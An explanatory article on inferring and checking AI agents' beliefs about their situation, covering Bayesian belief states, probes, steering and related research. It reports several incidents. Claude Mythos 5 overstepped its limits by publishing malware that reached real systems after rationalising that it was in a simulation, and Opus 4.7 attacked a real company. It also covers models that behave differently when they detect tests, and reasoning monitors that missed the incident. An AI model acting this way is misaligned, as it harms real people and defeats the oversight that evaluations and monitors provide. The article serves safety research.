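# Reading and checking a learning agent's beliefs about its situation

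## Beliefs, scenarios and what counts as an explanation

A learning agent is a program that takes in observations and chooses actions in a way it learned from training rather than from hand-written rules. It rarely sees everything relevant to its task. A robot's camera shows one of several corridors that look alike. A language model working in a computer terminal receives text and has to infer from it what sort of machine it is operating and for whom. A *scenario* is a situation the agent may be in. A *hypothesis* is a scenario that someone has stated explicitly, in words or as a labeled variable, so that a person can say what it would mean for it to be true, such as "the robot is on the fourth floor" or "this is a test". Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained models, try to find out which hypotheses an agent favors and why. This is hard because the agent's inference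 is usually encoded in thousands of unlabeled numbers.

A language model's hypothesis that it is in a test, and not in real use, has become a practical worry. Developers use tests to predict how a model will behave after release, and those predictions become less reliable if the model recognizes tests and behaves differently in them. Models often do recognize tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) summarizes a November 2026 study by two OpenAI researchers in which six models wrote that they were under evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of roughly comparable real ones.

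Claude Mythos 5, a language model made by Anthropic, made the opposite mistake in a security exercise in 2026. Its task was to find a secret hidden on another machine, and the prompt said that everything was a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had left the machines on the open internet, and the model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model acknowledged early in its written reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack. It then decided that it was in a simulation, on the grounds that it did not recognize the authorities behind the connections' security certificates (they were genuine) and that the system clocks showed the year 2026.

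Anthropic first reported that the model believed it was in a simulation. In a later, longer assessment, the company partly retracted this, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about belief "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Three questions about an agent need separate answers: what it believes about its situation, which observations led it to that belief, and whether the belief affects what it does. For the first, Anthropic had Mythos 5's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. Anthropic also had some readings of the model's internal activity, which weakly suggested that the statements were sometimes more confident than the internal state or inconsistent with it. For the second, separate copies of the model looked at each tool output from the incident in isolation, and they were much more likely to take it as a sign of a real system. For the third,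 the investigators restarted the model from points in the transcript and edited what it saw. Clearer signs that the situation was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Decision theory describes an agent whose beliefs are explicit. Without some description like this, it is hard to say what would count as a good answer to any of the three questions.

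### The belief state

The standard model of an agent that cannot see its whole world is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought it from operations research into artificial intelligence. A POMDP has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, and a rule giving the probability of each next state for each present state and action. ("Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier.) A reward function gives a score to each action in each state. The agent never sees the state itself. It instead receives one of a set of possible observations, and a second rule gives the probability of each observation in each state.

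The agent can keep a *belief state*, which gives a probability for every possible state of the world, based on everything the agent has observed and done so far. A single best guess would not be enough, because it leaves out how uncertain the agent is. The robot described by Kaelbling and colleagues, for example, may be nearly sure that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. With that much uncertainty, it should perhaps go and read a sign before doing anything else.

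After each action and observation the belief state changes as follows:

$$b'(s') \;\propto\; O(o \mid s') \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

Here $s$ is a state the world may have been in before the action, and $b(s)$ is the probability the agent gave it. $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the world moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$, and the sum $\sum_s$ runs over all possible starting states. $O(o \mid s')$ is the probability of making the new observation $o$ if the world is now in $s'$. (Kaelbling and colleagues let this probability depend on the action too.) $b'(s')$ is the agent's new probability for $s'$. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", and dividing the values for all $s'$ by their total makes them sum to 1.

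The sum predicts what state the world is probably in now, and the factor $O$ then corrects that prediction using what the agent saw. The prediction step is easy to forget. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) acknowledge in *Belief-State Engine* that an earlier version of their algorithm accidentally left it out, which gives wrong beliefs whenever the state can change.

Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of an agent in a corridor of four squares. Square 3 is the goal and looks different from the other three, which look the same. The agent starts with a probability of one third on each of squares 1, 2 and 4. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and a wall at either end keeps it where it is. After this move, the predicted probabilities for squares 1 to 4 are 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. The agent then doesn't see the goal, so the probability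 of square 3 drops to zero and the four values are rescaled to 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After another step east without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The agent is now fairly confident that it is in square 4, although it has only observed that it was not at the goal.

Two properties of the belief state matter for anyone who would like to read one. It is a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that once the agent has it, no further detail about its past would help it to predict the state or to earn more reward. If an agent carried an exact belief state and someone could print it out, the printout would contain everything the agent had learned about where it is. The other property is that the agent's own actions shape its evidence. The POMDP formalism draws no line between acting on the world and gathering information, since every action does some of both. One of the models in Anthropic's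 assessment, an unreleased research model, spent a good while testing whether the internet it could reach was real. (It concluded that it was on a full replica of the entire internet.)

### An ideal answer to "why"

Whether an agent is in a test does not normally change in the middle of a task. When the state stays put, $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is 1 for $s' = s$ and 0 otherwise, the sum collapses, and updating is plain multiplication by $O(o \mid s')$. Write that down once for "test" and once for "real use", divide one line by the other, and the scaling constant cancels:

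$$\frac{b'(\text{test})}{b'(\text{real})} = \frac{b(\text{test})}{b(\text{real})} \times \frac{O(o \mid \text{test})}{O(o \mid \text{real})}$$

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio* of the observation, its probability in a test divided by its probability in real use. The observation affects the belief only through this ratio.

Suppose an agent starts from odds of 1 to 9 that it is in a test, a probability of 10%. It sees a company name that looks invented, which is six times as common in tests as in real use. Its task has a single answer that a script could check, which is three times as common in tests. Then a web request returns a page of today's news, which is half as common in tests. Assume that the three cues are independent given the hypothesis, so that once the agent knows whether it is in a test, seeing one cue doesn't change the probability of the others. The numbers are invented,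 but the arithmetic is exactly what an ideal agent would do.

| | Likelihood ratio | Natural log | Odds of a test | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | −2.20 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Invented company name | 6 | +1.79 | 2 to 3 | 40% |
| Checkable answer | 3 | +1.10 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Live news page | 0.5 | −0.69 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The ratios multiply to 9, which cancels the starting odds. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each cue's contribution can be listed separately. The company name contributed more than the other two combined, and the news page shifted the odds in the opposite direction. These contributions fully explain why the agent thinks it is as likely as not to be in a test.

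The logarithm of a likelihood ratio goes by the name *weight of evidence*. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, trace the idea to the philosopher C. S. Peirce and the statistician I. J. Good, and propose it as a format for explaining the outputs of classifiers. More recently, *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) uses it to assess other explanation methods. Part of the appeal for Alvarez-Melis and colleagues is that it is contrastive. People tend to explain why one thing happened *rather than another*, and a ratio needs two hypotheses before it has a value at all. Another part is that the starting odds get a line of their own. Many explanation methods mix the two together, and people are notoriously bad at remembering base rates. (Even here, some of the ten machine-learning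 practitioners whom they interviewed struggled with the notion of a prior probability.)

The assumption that cues are independent is fragile, because cues in real text nearly always overlap. Suppose that invented companies mostly appear in tasks with checkable answers, so that the two cues together are only 9 times as probable in a test, instead of 18. The general formula handles this by conditioning each cue on the ones before it. If the company name comes first, it contributes a factor of 6 and the checkable answer contributes 1.5. If the checkable answer comes first, each contributes 3. The total is the same in either order, and with the news page included the agent ends at 33%. But the company name's contribution now depends on which cue comes first, so even a perfect reasoner has no unique way to divide the total among overlapping cues.

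Mythos 5's prompt had said "simulation", and an agent that trusted its prompt could well start with odds of 99 to 1 in favor of that. If it then saw something ten times as probable on the real internet as in a simulation, the odds would fall to about 10 to 1, and an agent that reasoned perfectly would still answer "simulation" with 91% confidence. So the model's failure to change its answer under moderate evidence does not by itself show bad reasoning. The copies that read the tool outputs as signs of a real system saw them without the preceding context, so some of the difference between their answers and the model's may come from a different starting point. Anthropic does judge the reasoning biased, and has other evidence for this. For instance, the model several times responded to a sign that the system was real by remarking that its next step would work either way.

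A strong starting belief cannot excuse the action, because even a 9% chance of attacking a real company is a good reason to stop. Anthropic finds two separate faults, "biased reasoning" in the step from evidence to belief and "recklessness" in the step from belief to action.

### Activations, probes and steering

A trained network comes with no such table. First, nobody listed its hypotheses. Someone decided in advance that the choice in the table above was "test" or "real use", but a network in training never receives such a list and may divide up its situations differently. In one of the other incidents that Anthropic examined, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognized that its target was a real company but attacked anyway, assuming that the company was part of the exercise. When the investigators added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. For that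 model, "am I allowed?" was much closer to the right question than "is this real?"

The evidence is also mixed together. A neural network processes its input in layers, and at each layer and each moment it computes a vector, a long list of numbers called an *activation*. In a language model, the activation at a given word may draw on all the text so far. The odd certificate and the date on the clock each affect thousands of these numbers, as do the grammar of the sentence and the topic of the document, so neither clue has an entry of its own.

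The agent may also have no belief to find. Chattopadhayay and Halder argue that a language-model agent, as commonly deployed, maps a transcript to an action without carrying an explicit probability distribution forward. Such an agent may act differently when the same evidence comes in a different order or format, even if an ideal reasoner would end up with the same belief. They seem right that nothing in the design forces the agent to form a belief. Training could still produce something close to one, but it would take experiments to find out.

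The basic instrument for such experiments is the *probe*, or decoder: a small model trained to predict a labeled property from activations. Collect activations from many situations, label each one "test" or "real", and fit a formula that separates them. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds everything up:

$$\text{log odds of "test"} = w \cdot h + c$$

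where $h$ is the activation, $w$ the list of weights and $c$ a constant. The output is in the same units as the ledger, which makes it tempting to read as the agent's belief. There are two reasons to hold back. The constant $c$ absorbs the mix of examples in the probe's training data; a probe trained on equal numbers of tests and real cases has starting odds of 1 to 1 built in, whatever the agent's own may be. More seriously, the labels recorded what the situation *was*. The probe therefore estimates how well an outsider could guess the truth from the activation, and an outsider with a good formula might guess well even if the agent itself draws no conclusion.

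*Steering* goes in the other direction. Instead of reading the activation, the experimenter changes it, by adding a vector that stands for some property, and then watches what the agent does:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha v$$

One common way to get $v$ is to take the average activation over test situations and subtract the average over real ones. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ weakens the property. If adding the "test" vector makes the agent behave as it does in tests, then something along that direction affects behavior. It is less certain what that something is, because the difference between the averages also includes any differences in style and length between the two sets of texts. A large enough $\alpha$ will also disrupt almost any network, so a change in behavior is weak evidence for the hypothesis unless it is the *particular* change the hypothesis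 predicts.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces a reader, and *faithful* if it is true of the process that produced the behavior. A fluent model can produce any number of plausible explanations. An explanation that contains claims that are not true of the input or the model is usually called a *confabulation*. Anthropic encountered this problem in practice when it tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or reckless behavior. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was a simulation.

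Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022) point out in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* that a network's raw activations are a perfectly faithful account of what it computes, because they produce its output. But they are no use to a human reader. It is harder to give a faithful account in words a person understands.

Roy and colleagues note that "faithfulness" has no standard definition, and they give two of their own. Both concern an agent with an attached decoder that reports a belief, such as "the duck is in the red room".

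- *Correlational faithfulness* is the degree to which the agent's behavior is consistent with the report. The decoder says red, and the agent goes to the red room.
- *Causal faithfulness* is the degree to which behavior would follow the report if someone changed it. An experimenter overwrites "red" with "blue", and the agent goes to the blue room.

The causal property is much the stronger one, and an ordinary probe cannot have it. The agent computes its action and the probe computes its report from the same activation, so changing the report does not affect the action. Roy and colleagues got around this by training an agent to take its own reports as input. Steering comes closer than an ordinary probe because it changes the activation itself. However, it tests the direction along which the experimenter pushed the activation, and does not show whether the probe's label describes that direction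 correctly.

Correlation can also mislead in a single case. The research model that had tested its internet connection stopped as soon as it concluded that its target was real, which looks as if the belief made it stop. But when Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, it kept attacking on most of the other trajectories.

These definitions rest on a distinction between information that is *present* in an activation and information that the agent *uses*. Roy and colleagues' central complaint about decoders is that a successful one proves that information is present but doesn't show whether the agent uses it. A network's activations carry plenty of information that makes no difference to its next action, and a good probe will find it anyway.

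Developers have begun to build the distinction into their measurements. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the scale that Anthropic applied to Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator examines each transcript with interpretability tools, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means that the internal readouts show no awareness of a test. Scores from 2 to 5 cover weak evidence of awareness, or awareness that is present but unconnected to anything the model does. At 6 and above, the readouts link the awareness to a concrete choice, and 43% of the transcripts scored that high. cheema objects that the score gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. A transcript could score 8 whether suspecting a test made the model behave better or worse.

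Experiments on behavior can measure the direction and size of an effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the start of a task that tempts models to cheat. The line said that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. With it, Claude Fable 5.2 took the illegitimate shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result very tentative, after a couple of days' work, and it concerns a single environment. It suggests that two closely related models can respond very differently to the same sentence. But the experiment changed the input rather than the belief directly, so it cannot show whether Fable 5.2 concluded that it was in a test and acted on that, or had simply learned to be careful around words like "benchmark".

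## Recurrent agents that track hidden states without being taught to

An agent trained only on rewards may or may not form a belief about its situation. This is easiest to check in a task small enough that an experimenter can compute the correct belief independently and compare it with the numbers inside the agent. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) made this comparison for recurrent networks in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*. A *recurrent* network processes its input one step at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its *hidden state*, from each step to the next, so anything the agent remembers must be in that vector.

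### Comparing the hidden state with the correct belief

Lambrechts and colleagues trained their networks to estimate a *Q-function*. For a given history of observations and actions, the Q-value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterward, with later rewards counting slightly less. An agent with accurate Q-values only needs to pick the action with the highest one. During training, the network's estimate for an action moves toward the reward that followed plus the network's estimate of the most reward the agent can collect from the next step on. The network never receives the true state, and nothing in the procedure refers to beliefs or probabilities.

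There is still a reason to expect something like a belief, because the two update rules have the same form:

$$h_t = u(h_{t-1};\, a_{t-1}, o_t) \qquad\qquad b_t = f(b_{t-1};\, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

On the left, the network computes its new hidden state $h_t$ from the old one, the last action and the new observation, using a learned rule $u$. On the right, $f$ is the exact belief update. Because the belief is a sufficient statistic, a network whose $u$ matched $f$ would lose no relevant information. But a cruder memory might also be enough, and only an experiment can show which one training produces.

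One of the test environments was the T-Maze. The agent starts at one end of a corridor 50 or 100 steps long, and its first observation indicates whether the treasure lies up or down at the far end. The rest of the corridor looks the same until the junction. The agent gets 4 points for reaching the treasure and loses 0.1 for bumping into a wall. In a harder version, it has a 30% chance at each step of moving in a random direction, so it loses track of exactly where it is. Lambrechts and colleagues could compute the belief exactly in the T-Maze. In the other environment, Mountain Hike, the agent walks toward a summit and observes only a noisy reading of its altitude. Positions are continuous, so they approximated the belief with a *particle filter*, which keeps a set of guessed positions, moves each guess as the action would move the agent, and gives more weight to guesses that fit the new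 reading. A variant of the hike also hides which way the agent is facing.

To compare hidden states with beliefs, they used *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(h; b) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(h, b)}{p(h)\,p(b)}\right]$$

The fraction is a likelihood ratio. It compares how probable a hidden state and a belief are as a pair from the same moment with how probable they are as a pair from unrelated moments. Nobody can evaluate these probabilities directly for long vectors, so Lambrechts and colleagues trained a second network $T$ to give high scores to true pairs and low scores to shuffled ones. Any such scoring function gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

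$$I(h; b) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[T(h,b)] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{T(h,b)}\big]$$

Training $T$ raises the bound toward the true value. The results are in bits, where one bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

The information and the agents' return (their total reward) both rose during training. In the 50-step maze, the best networks reached about 6.5 bits. The maximum was 6.67 bits, because the maze has 51 positions and two layouts, which makes 102 situations, and $\log_2 102 = 6.67$. Almost everything in the correct belief could therefore be recovered from the hidden state of a network that had only learned to predict rewards. In the 100-step maze, the best networks reached about 7.0 of a possible 7.66 bits.

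Across five designs of recurrent network and many points in training, information and return were correlated in every environment:

| Environment | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, 50 steps | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-Maze, 100 steps | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| T-Maze, 50 steps, random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Mountain Hike, hidden orientation | 0.60 | 0.62 |

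Part of this correlation is unsurprising, since any two quantities that rise during training will correlate whether or not one helps the other. Designs that earned less reward at a given point in training also tended to have less information about the belief, which is more telling.

In the two mazes without random moves, no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum return, and Lambrechts and colleagues conclude that an optimal policy requires a minimum amount of information. That seems too strong. To act perfectly in this maze, the agent only has to remember one bit, up or down, and walk until it sees the junction. The other 5.67 bits are about its position in the corridor. The networks probably tracked position because of what they were learning to predict: each step of delay takes 2% off the value of the treasure, so the correct Q-values differ from one square to the next even where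 the best action is the same. (Lambrechts and colleagues themselves note that a Q-function generally requires a richer memory than the best policy does.)

The example also shows a limit of using mutual information to read beliefs. Mutual information measures the total information the hidden state contains about the belief, without separating one hypothesis from another. A network could score 5.67 bits by encoding its exact position in the corridor and nothing about where the treasure was. Testing for the hypothesis "the treasure is up" would require a decoder for that variable.

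For the third finding, Lambrechts and colleagues added one or four variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward. The agent received noisy readings of them along with its normal observations, so a perfect Bayesian reasoner would have tracked them too. During training, the hidden states generally came to contain less information about the correct belief over these variables and more about the correct belief over the relevant ones. Both trends continued long after the policy had become optimal. One of the five designs was an exception in the T-Maze. Its information about the irrelevant variables did not fall, and when there were four irrelevant variables, it also failed to earn a high return.

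When four irrelevant variables were added to the T-Maze, the hidden state of one standard design still contained more information about them than about the maze, because there is much more information in four drifting numbers. A decoder would have found a lot of information that did not help the agent. All three findings come from decoding and correlation. Lambrechts and colleagues never changed a hidden state to see whether the agent would act differently, so they showed that the information was present but not how the agent used it.

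### Maps in the memories of blind agents

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) interfered with an agent's memory. They trained blind agents to walk to a given point, such as 5 meters north and 2 meters west of the start, in virtual copies of real houses. At each step, the agents received only the coordinates of the goal and their own position and heading relative to the start. They could move forward 25 centimeters, turn left or right by 10 degrees, or stop. The reward depended on progress toward the goal and on stopping there. The agents used a standard recurrent network with no component designed for maps.

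In houses they had never been in, the agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time. Their routes were far from the shortest, and they scored 62.9% on a measure that combines success with path length. A hand-written program that walks toward the goal and follows any wall it hits scored 46%, even though it was given the better direction at each wall.

These agents could not see walls and had no collision sensor, but they could infer a collision when they tried to move forward and their position changed by an unusual amount. Wijmans and colleagues trained a linear decoder to predict from the agent's memory whether its last action had caused a collision, and it was right 98% of the time. When they kept only the 10 most useful of the memory's 3,072 neurons, it was still right 96% of the time. This is among the clearest hypotheses about its situation that anyone has found in an agent of this kind.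 The evidence again comes only from decoding, because the experimenters did not switch these neurons off to test whether the agent used them.

They decoded maps in a similar way. A separate network took the agent's memory at the end of a trip and predicted which spots near its path were open floor. They scored each map by dividing the area where prediction and truth overlapped by the total area the two covered. The average was 32.5%, against 12.5% for maps decoded from the memory of an untrained network that had been walked along the same path. Some of the content of these maps comes from the decoder. When an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, making a corridor. The agent may have had no belief about the second wall, because a decoder trained on many houses can learn that walls come in pairs.

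To test whether the agents used their memory, Wijmans and colleagues rebuilt it at every step from only the most recent observations. With a single observation, success fell to nearly zero, and performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, or 89 meters of walking. Agents trained from the beginning with a memory of 256 steps, the longest that was practical, also did worse than those with unlimited memory. This suggests that the first agents didn't fail merely because they were unfamiliar with a short memory. The agents therefore depend on what happened hundreds of steps ago, although shortening the memory doesn't show which part of it matters.

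The second intervention was a transplant. After an agent had reached its goal, a second blind agent started the same trip with a copy of the first agent's final memory. The second agent had trained separately, with transplanted memories of this kind. It scored 85.0% for efficiency, compared with 62.9% for the first agent. This comparison slightly favors the second agent, because it skipped the trips on which the first had failed. Second agents given a blank memory or the memory of an untrained network are a better comparison, and both scored 13 points lower than those given the real memory. The transplant worked equally well for the return trip. On trips where the first agent had taken a poor route, the second cut through places where the first had never been, though its path was on average only 0.32 meters from the nearest point of the first agent's path (0.55 meters on the return trip).

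The transplant is good causal evidence that the memory contains usable information about the layout of the house. But the second agent learned to use these memories in its own training, so its shortcuts don't prove that the first agent used its memory as a map. Together, the two interventions show that the original agent needs its long memory and that *some* agent can navigate by the spatial information in it.

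The maps are also incomplete. Wijmans and colleagues labeled 216 trips by hand and found that 62% included at least one excursion, where the agent wandered off and looped back. The average excursion lasted 101 steps. When they trained decoders to recover the agent's past positions from its memory, the decoders made larger errors on excursions than on the rest of the route. The agent had kept less information about those parts of the house, presumably because they did not help it reach the goal.

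Agents with a depth camera gave mixed results. By the same overlap measure, maps decoded from a trained agent's memory were slightly worse than those from an untrained network, 40.1% against 42.9%. By another measure of accuracy they were better, 61.8% against 53.1%. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that a camera allows easier solutions, so training no longer pushes the agent to build a map. An agent that can see a wall has less need to remember it. The untrained network's score is also a reason for caution about decoders in general, because even a network with random weights passes on enough of its input for a decoder to draw a fair map.

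### What competence guarantees

These are experiments on particular agents. A mathematical argument could in principle show that *any* sufficiently capable agent must contain a model of its world, however it was trained. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem of this kind for agents that see the full state and never act at random. It does not apply to agents that only pursue immediate outcomes, whose behavior need not reveal anything about how the world works. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended it to agents that receive only observations and may randomize. The conditions are as follows:

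- The environment has finitely many states and actions, its transition probabilities stay fixed, and it is possible to get from any state to any other.
- The agent accepts a goal as input. Goals are sequences of up to $2n+1$ subgoals, or either-or combinations of such sequences, and they refer to the *true* states of the world.
- On all these goals, the agent succeeds with at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable probability, where $\delta$ is less than one half.
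- Success does not depend on how long the agent takes.

Then, for any states $s$ and $s'$ and any action $a$, someone who can only give the agent goals and watch what it does can estimate the probability $p = T(s' \mid s, a)$ that the action leads from $s$ to $s'$. The estimate $\hat p$ satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)L}{n}} + \frac{2L}{3n} + \frac{1}{n}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

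The proof estimates $p$ from the agent's first action, using a goal that the agent can meet in two ways. If it takes action $a$ first, the transition to $s'$ must then happen at most $k$ times in the next $n$ attempts. If it takes a different action first, the transition must happen more than $k$ times. A capable agent will favor "more than $k$" when $k$ is small and "at most $k$" when $k$ is large. The value of $k$ at which it switches, divided by $n$, is the estimate of $p$. If $\delta$ were one half, the agent could choose by tossing a coin every time, and its choices would reveal nothing about $p$. For $p = 0.35$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the proof guarantees an error of at most 0.23 with 20 attempts and about 0.02 with 1,000, so it guarantees a precise model only if the agent is competent at extremely long goals.

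The result holds even if every state produces the same observation and the agent can never tell where it is. Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and notes that the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it has done so, because the goal refers to true states and the agent sees only observations. After its opening bet, the agent can succeed by moving at random. It needs to know how likely the transition is, but not when it occurs.

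The "world model" in this theorem is therefore knowledge of how the world changes (the $T$ in the belief update), not a belief state. An agent could satisfy every condition without knowing what situation it is in. Cifuentes also notes that the theorem might be false if there is a penalty for taking too long, and that it fails if the goals refer to observations. For example, in a world where everything looks the same, an agent with goals about what it observes can be optimal without knowing anything about the transitions. And since the method infers the model from the agent's choices, it doesn't show where in the network the model is or whether it takes a form that anyone could decode.

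### Distinctions that reward never tests

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a result closer to the question of belief. It concerns an agent that bets on what it will observe after a fixed series of actions. Suppose that two different histories end in the same observation, and that the agent's memory is identical after both. After the first history the event has a 90% chance of happening, and after the second a 10% chance. The agent cannot tell the two apart, so it has to bet the same way in both cases, and over equal numbers of each it wins half of its bets whatever it does. An agent that remembered the difference would win nine in ten. The forgetful agent thus falls short of the best possible result by $1 - 0.5/0.9$, or 44%. In general,

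$$\text{average shortfall} \;\ge\; q \cdot \frac{2\gamma}{1 + 2\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is how far the two probabilities are from one half (0.4 in the example) and $q$ is how often the agent faces a bet that turns on a difference its memory has lost. An agent with a small enough shortfall must therefore keep such histories apart.

Even then, the agent may not store a full probability. Nayebi proves that simple bets of this kind cannot in general reveal the agent's probabilities, because the best bet is the same at 60% as at 90%. Recovering a probability takes bets at many different odds. If an agent's rewards depended only on which of two hypotheses was more likely, it could store just that, and a decoder output of "91%" would be more precise than the agent needed.

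If no bet depends on the difference between two histories, then $q$ is zero and so is the bound. Nayebi says explicitly that no theorem can guarantee that an agent will distinguish states its goals never test. An agent can therefore receive clear evidence that it is in a scenario and still not represent that scenario, because its reward never depended on it. The drifting variables of Lambrechts and colleagues and the excursions of Wijmans and colleagues are partial examples, in which the agents had the evidence but kept less of it.

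This makes a decoder's result harder to interpret, whether it succeeds or fails. If a decoder trained to detect whether an agent is in a test does no better than chance, the decoder may be too weak, or the agent may have no such belief because nothing in its training ever depended on one. If the decoder succeeds, the information may still be left over from the input, as it was in the untrained network whose memory yielded a fair map. For an agent that learns only from rewards, it helps to ask first whether anything the network had to predict during training depended on the hypothesis. As in the T-Maze, the network may have had to predict much more than its best actions require.

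## Transformers that reproduce the Bayesian belief

An agent that learns from rewards has reason to keep only the information that affects its rewards. A network that learns to predict its next observation has reason to keep more, because most differences between two situations eventually affect what it observes. Language models start out as predictors of this kind, trained to predict the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Nobody can calculate the correct belief about the situation behind a piece of real text, so in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small networks of the same type on sequences from simple random processes. For these sequences, the correct belief after every token can be calculated with arithmetic.

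### Two updates by hand

A *hidden Markov process* is a POMDP without the actions and rewards. An observer sees only the symbols that its hidden states produce.

Suppose that there are two states and that the process stays in its present state with probability 0.9 at each step. The symbol A has probability 0.8 in the first state and 0.3 in the second; otherwise the symbol is B. An observer who starts at 50/50 and sees an A should now give the first state a probability of

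$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.727$$

Before the next symbol the process may have switched, so the prediction for the first state slips to $0.727 \times 0.9 + 0.273 \times 0.1 = 0.682$. Then a second A arrives:

$$\frac{0.682 \times 0.8}{0.682 \times 0.8 + 0.318 \times 0.3} = 0.851$$

If the state could never change, two As would have given 88%. The possibility of a switch also makes recent symbols count for more than old ones. A followed by B gives the first state a probability of 38%, while B followed by A gives it 51%. A network that only counted As and Bs would get both wrong.

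### A fractal in a triangle

Shai and colleagues used a process called Mess3 in their main test. It has three hidden states and three tokens. In their version, the process stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. Each state has its own token, which it produces 85% of the time, and it produces each of the other two tokens 7.5% of the time.

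A belief about three states is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the center represents equal probability for all three. Starting from the center, an A moves the belief to 85% for the first state and 7.5% for each of the others. If a B follows, the belief becomes 36%, 59% and 5%.

The set of all reachable points is a fractal, a set built from shrunken copies of itself. After an A, the first state has a probability of at least 37%, whatever the observer believed before. The update for A therefore squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller, distorted triangle toward the first corner, and the updates for B and C do the same toward the other two corners. None of these three triangles contains the center, so no sequence of tokens leads back to it. The belief before the latest token was already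 confined to these three triangles, so each of them contains three smaller triangles and a gap of its own, and the pattern repeats at ever finer scales.

Shai and colleagues trained a *transformer*, the type of network behind today's language models, on sequences from this process. A transformer keeps a separate vector, the *residual stream*, for each position in the sequence, whereas a recurrent network passes a hidden state from one step to the next. Each layer adds to the residual stream in two steps. First, *attention* brings in information from earlier positions, and then a small network called an MLP transforms the result at each position separately. This transformer had four layers, 64 numbers in each residual stream and a context of ten tokens. It never received the process's hidden states or the probabilities that govern them.

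They then ran every possible input sequence through the trained network and used linear regression to fit a probe from the residual stream to the correct beliefs. The probe's target was the belief a perfect reasoner would hold, rather than the actual state of the process, so it had to reproduce that reasoner's uncertainty in thousands of contexts.

The fractal appeared in the activations. The mean squared error was 0.0004, a typical error of roughly 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it was 0.0003 for activations taken after the network's final normalization step. The fit held up when Shai and colleagues fitted the regression to a random 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs, so that each activation was paired with the belief from some other context, the regression put every point near the center of the triangle. This rules out the possibility that a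 regression on 64 numbers is flexible enough to produce any shape. The fractal also became clearer gradually during training, and networks that predicted better had smaller regression errors.

### Beliefs with the same forecast

The Mess3 fractal, however, might simply be a picture of the next-token forecasts that the network had learned to make. In the two-state example, the chance that the next symbol is A is $0.35 + 0.4p$, where $p$ is the probability of the first state, so anything that encodes the forecast also encodes the belief. The same is true of Mess3. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that its beliefs and next-token probabilities are linearly equivalent, so a linear probe cannot show which of them a network represents.

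In other processes, observers with different beliefs can make the same next-token prediction. One example from Shai and colleagues repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees "01" can be certain that the random bit comes next. An observer who sees "10" can't tell whether the pattern's fixed 0 or its fixed 1 comes next. Both should give even odds for the next token. For the token after that, the first observer can be sure of a 0, while the second should expect a 1 with 75% probability. A predictor that treated the two situations as the same because their next-token predictions match would do worse one step later.

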